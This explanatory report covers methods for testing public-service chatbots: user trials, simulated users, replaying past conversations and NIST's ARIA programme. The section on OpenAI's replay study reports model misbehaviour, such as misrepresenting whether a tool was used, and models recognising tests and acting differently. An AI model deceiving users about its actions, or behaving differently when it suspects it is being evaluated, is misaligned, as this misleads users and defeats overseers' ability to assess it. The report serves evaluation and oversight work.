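*Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that GDS used conversation logs to find failures. But when a user believes a wrong answer and leaves satisfied, the log can look like a success. The invented department therefore records its forecast of 11.2%, opens the chatbot to 20,000 people and phones a random 1,000 of them a month later. Advisers compare what those people did with what they should have done. If all 1,000 answer, the margin of error is about two percentage points. The calls are expensive, and by then some users will have received bad advice. If one group mostly stops after a single visit, the department should ask why before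 opening the chatbot to everyone.

Users also need another way to get help in the meantime. The British government's announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, promises that helplines will remain available.

### Where the comparison with biometrics weakens

Advice can be partly right, unlike a fingerprint match, which is either right or wrong. For example, the advice might name the correct benefit but leave out the deadline. Graders may disagree about whether that is a failure, so the department needs two graders and a written rule for such cases.

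An automatic check doesn't avoid the problem. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people acted as airline and shop customers dealing with an AI agent. The benchmark's automatic check compared the final database with the expected one. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some participants may have been wrong too, since a customer can't see the database.

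The range of possible tasks is also unlimited. Warehouse employees all do the same thing at the door, but two people can ask the benefits chatbot about completely different problems. The department could write 50 tasks and give each person five at random, but then only about ten people from each subgroup would attempt any one task. A person could also look hard to serve only because she drew difficult tasks. Generalized linear mixed models, a family of statistical methods, can help separate the effect of the person from the difficulty of the tasks. NIST has used them to estimate the uncertainty in benchmark scores for 22 language models.

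The product may change before the results are ready. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* reports that GOV.UK Chat's assessed accuracy rose from an early 76% to 90%, so a forecast from the early figure would have been too pessimistic. The interface also changed. The web version opened with three messages, including a warning that answers might be inaccurate. *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) explains that designers condensed them into one for the smaller screen. The designers thought it was just as clear, but a web trial couldn't have tested whether app users noticed the warning.

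In one respect a chatbot is easier to test than a fingerprint reader, because even a failed conversation leaves a transcript that other people can regrade later.

### Simulated users

Recruiting 600 people takes time, so many developers have a second language model play the user. In the Oxford medical study, such simulated patients did much better than real people. Zhou and colleagues found a similar gap in customer service when they gave the same 165 tasks and the same agent to people and to 31 simulators. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and 77.8% of those with the most favourable simulator. A developer who relied on that simulator would have forecast a failure rate of 22% when the rate with people was 36%.

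The simulators were easier customers than people because they tended to give all their details at once and rarely complained. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% of people's messages. In a small experiment with one model, asking the simulator to behave more like a person made some habits more realistic, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on the study's 100-point scale.

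Seshadri and colleagues examined whether simulated users represent some groups better than others. People in four countries each did four shopping tasks, drawn from a pool of 18, with an agent based on GPT-4o. The researchers had chosen the tasks so that the agent's success rate with simulated users ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, for an average of 50%. These are the rates with people in the United States:

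| | Standard American English | African American Vernacular English |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | 50.6% | 39.4% |
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% |

The simulated average was almost exactly right for the first group and about 11 points too high for the second. For the oldest speakers of African American Vernacular English it was nearly 17 points too high, although that figure is based on only 22 people. The dialect difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between young people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States were small enough to be due to chance.

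Even for the first group, the average was accurate only because errors at different levels of task difficulty cancelled out. At each level, the simulated rate was off by about 12 points on average.

Testing with simulated users can also lead developers to fix the wrong problems. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated users, but only 24% of those with people. They blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people, though some of those "user errors" came from misunderstandings that a better agent might have cleared up.

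The best evidence for simulation comes from choosing between versions of one product. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared failure scores for four versions of a customer-service agent at Nubank, a Brazilian bank, in simulated and real conversations. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the simulator. The simulator correctly identified the best and worst versions and swapped the middle two. A simpler simulator ranked the best version last.

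The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74, but with only four versions, unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least that high about 13% of the time. The simulated customers also wrote much more. The customer wrote 50 words or fewer in 89% of the real conversations, compared with 22% of the simulated ones.

Live tests give stronger support. Nubank screened 29 configurations in over 16,000 simulated conversations, then refined one and tried it on real customers. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human rose by 8.8 percentage points, and satisfaction didn't change significantly. That is a good result for the bank, but the completed sessions could include customers who left with a wrong answer. The reported averages also don't show whether any group did worse.

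The benefits department could use simulated users to find broken features and discard poor versions cheaply before recruiting anyone. Simulated users can't replace participants from the six subgroups, because the simulator may be least accurate for the people the department is most worried about.

### Replaying old conversations

A company that already runs a chatbot can test a new model on past conversations with the old one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take a random sample of past conversations, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply, and another model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about whether it used a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the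 new model will misbehave after release.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's older tests with difficult prompts also covered, the method was right 92% of the time and the older tests were right 54% of the time.

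Forecasting the rate itself was harder. For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations was no more accurate overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as for the previous model, although it was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed substantially. The worst forecast was for the model using a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the live system, including one they have since fixed.

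Replays also make it less likely that a language model will recognize a test and behave differently, a problem fingerprint testers don't have. When the researchers asked a model to pick out the tests, it flagged 99% to 100% of conversations from traditional evaluations but only 5% of real ones. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to 5%.

A replay stops after one reply, so it can't show whether the user understood the reply, asked again or gave up. The sample left out business customers, users who had opted out of sharing their data and conversations with attached files. People who had already abandoned the old chatbot would also be missing from recent logs. Because the published results are rates per reply, they don't show whether a few people received most of the bad replies.

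OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the company has started simulating deployment alongside its other pre-release checks. Outsiders can try the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, but forecasts based on WildChat were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data.

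With participants' consent, the benefits department could give the opening messages from its trial to each new version of the chatbot and have advisers compare the answers. This would quickly show whether an update gives worse advice to people who write short or misspelled messages, but it would not show whether those people would act on the advice correctly.

### What testing programmes do now

NIST's programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) is the nearest official equivalent to the three types of biometric evaluation. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing. Model testing uses fixed prompts to confirm what a system can do, red teaming has people try to make it misbehave, and field testing has people use it normally. NIST calls the field-testing setting "pseudo-real world conditions", so this level is closer to a scenario evaluation than an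 operational one. One of its aims is to learn "whether, how often, and for whom" an interaction does good or harm.

In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organizations submitted seven applications to the pilot. Field testers asked about a television series without wanting spoilers, planned a meal around their own dietary needs, and planned a trip. They chatted for as long as they liked, then rated the information and how likely they were to act on it. Trained annotators also assessed conversations from all three levels.

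NIST (2025) gives example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk:

| | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing | Field testing, annotators only | Field testing, users only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 3.06 | 1.67 |
| TV spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 3.58 | 5.00 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 3.56 | 2.03 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, but the results within each row can be compared with some caution. Fixed prompts gave a lower risk than field testing for two applications and a much higher one for the meal planner. The meal planner had only eight fixed prompts, including awkward requests such as hamburgers and hot dogs for someone with coeliac disease. Ordinary users may have made easier requests.

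Users of the trip and meal planners saw less risk than annotators did. This is consistent with some users not noticing wrong information, though users and annotators also answered different questions. The example scores combine all users of an application, so they don't show which groups of users face more risk.

ARIA doesn't certify products, as GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* points out. The newer guidance also leaves much to the tester. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a draft four-stage method for building a test around an organization's own goals, and comments on it closed in October. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sought comments on a separate draft about benchmarks. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, is also meant for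 evaluators but doesn't cover how to interpret results.

NIST has also started a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, initially for image analysis (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). This stops developers from training on the answers. In ISO/IEC's terms, the programme is a technology evaluation.

GOV.UK Chat had more contact with its eventual users. Two public pilots involved more than 10,000 people and over 26,000 questions, according to Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots*. But the 99 people with set tasks are more useful for comparing subgroups than the thousands who each asked two or three questions of their own. Splitting those 99 people equally into six subgroups would put 16 or 17 in each. Even if nobody in a subgroup failed,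 its true failure rate could be as high as 18%.

### Are user trials too slow and expensive?

Developers can reasonably object that a trial like this would outlast the version it tests. Nubank spent an average of 21 days on each of ten versions of one agent. After it began using simulation, it spent an average of 4.4 days on each of five versions of the successor. A batch of 100 simulated conversations took less than ten minutes. The successor built on the earlier work, so simulation may not explain all of the speed-up. At that pace, a two-month trial would cover one version while the team finished another 13.

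The money is easier to justify. Seshadri and colleagues allowed 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks, so 600 people doing five tasks each would need nearly 500 hours. If two advisers spend five minutes each on every final answer, grading would take another 500 hours. At an illustrative £30 an hour, the total is about £30,000 before recruitment and management. This is small for a service with a million users, but could be too much for a charity with 2,000.

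Speed is a more serious problem, since GSA needed nine months to recruit about 4,000 people for its identity study. However, few updates need a full trial. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. The department could reserve the full trial for a new model, a new interface or a new group of users.

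For other updates, the department could keep a panel of 20 people per subgroup. If a fault makes 18% of screen-reader users fail most tasks, a panel of 20 has a 98% chance of including at least one affected person, and staff can watch that person's screen to find the cause. But the panel would probably miss a rise in failures from 24% to 30% spread evenly across people with reading difficulties. The department would also have to replace panel members regularly, because people who have tested ten versions are no longer typical of first-time chatbot users.
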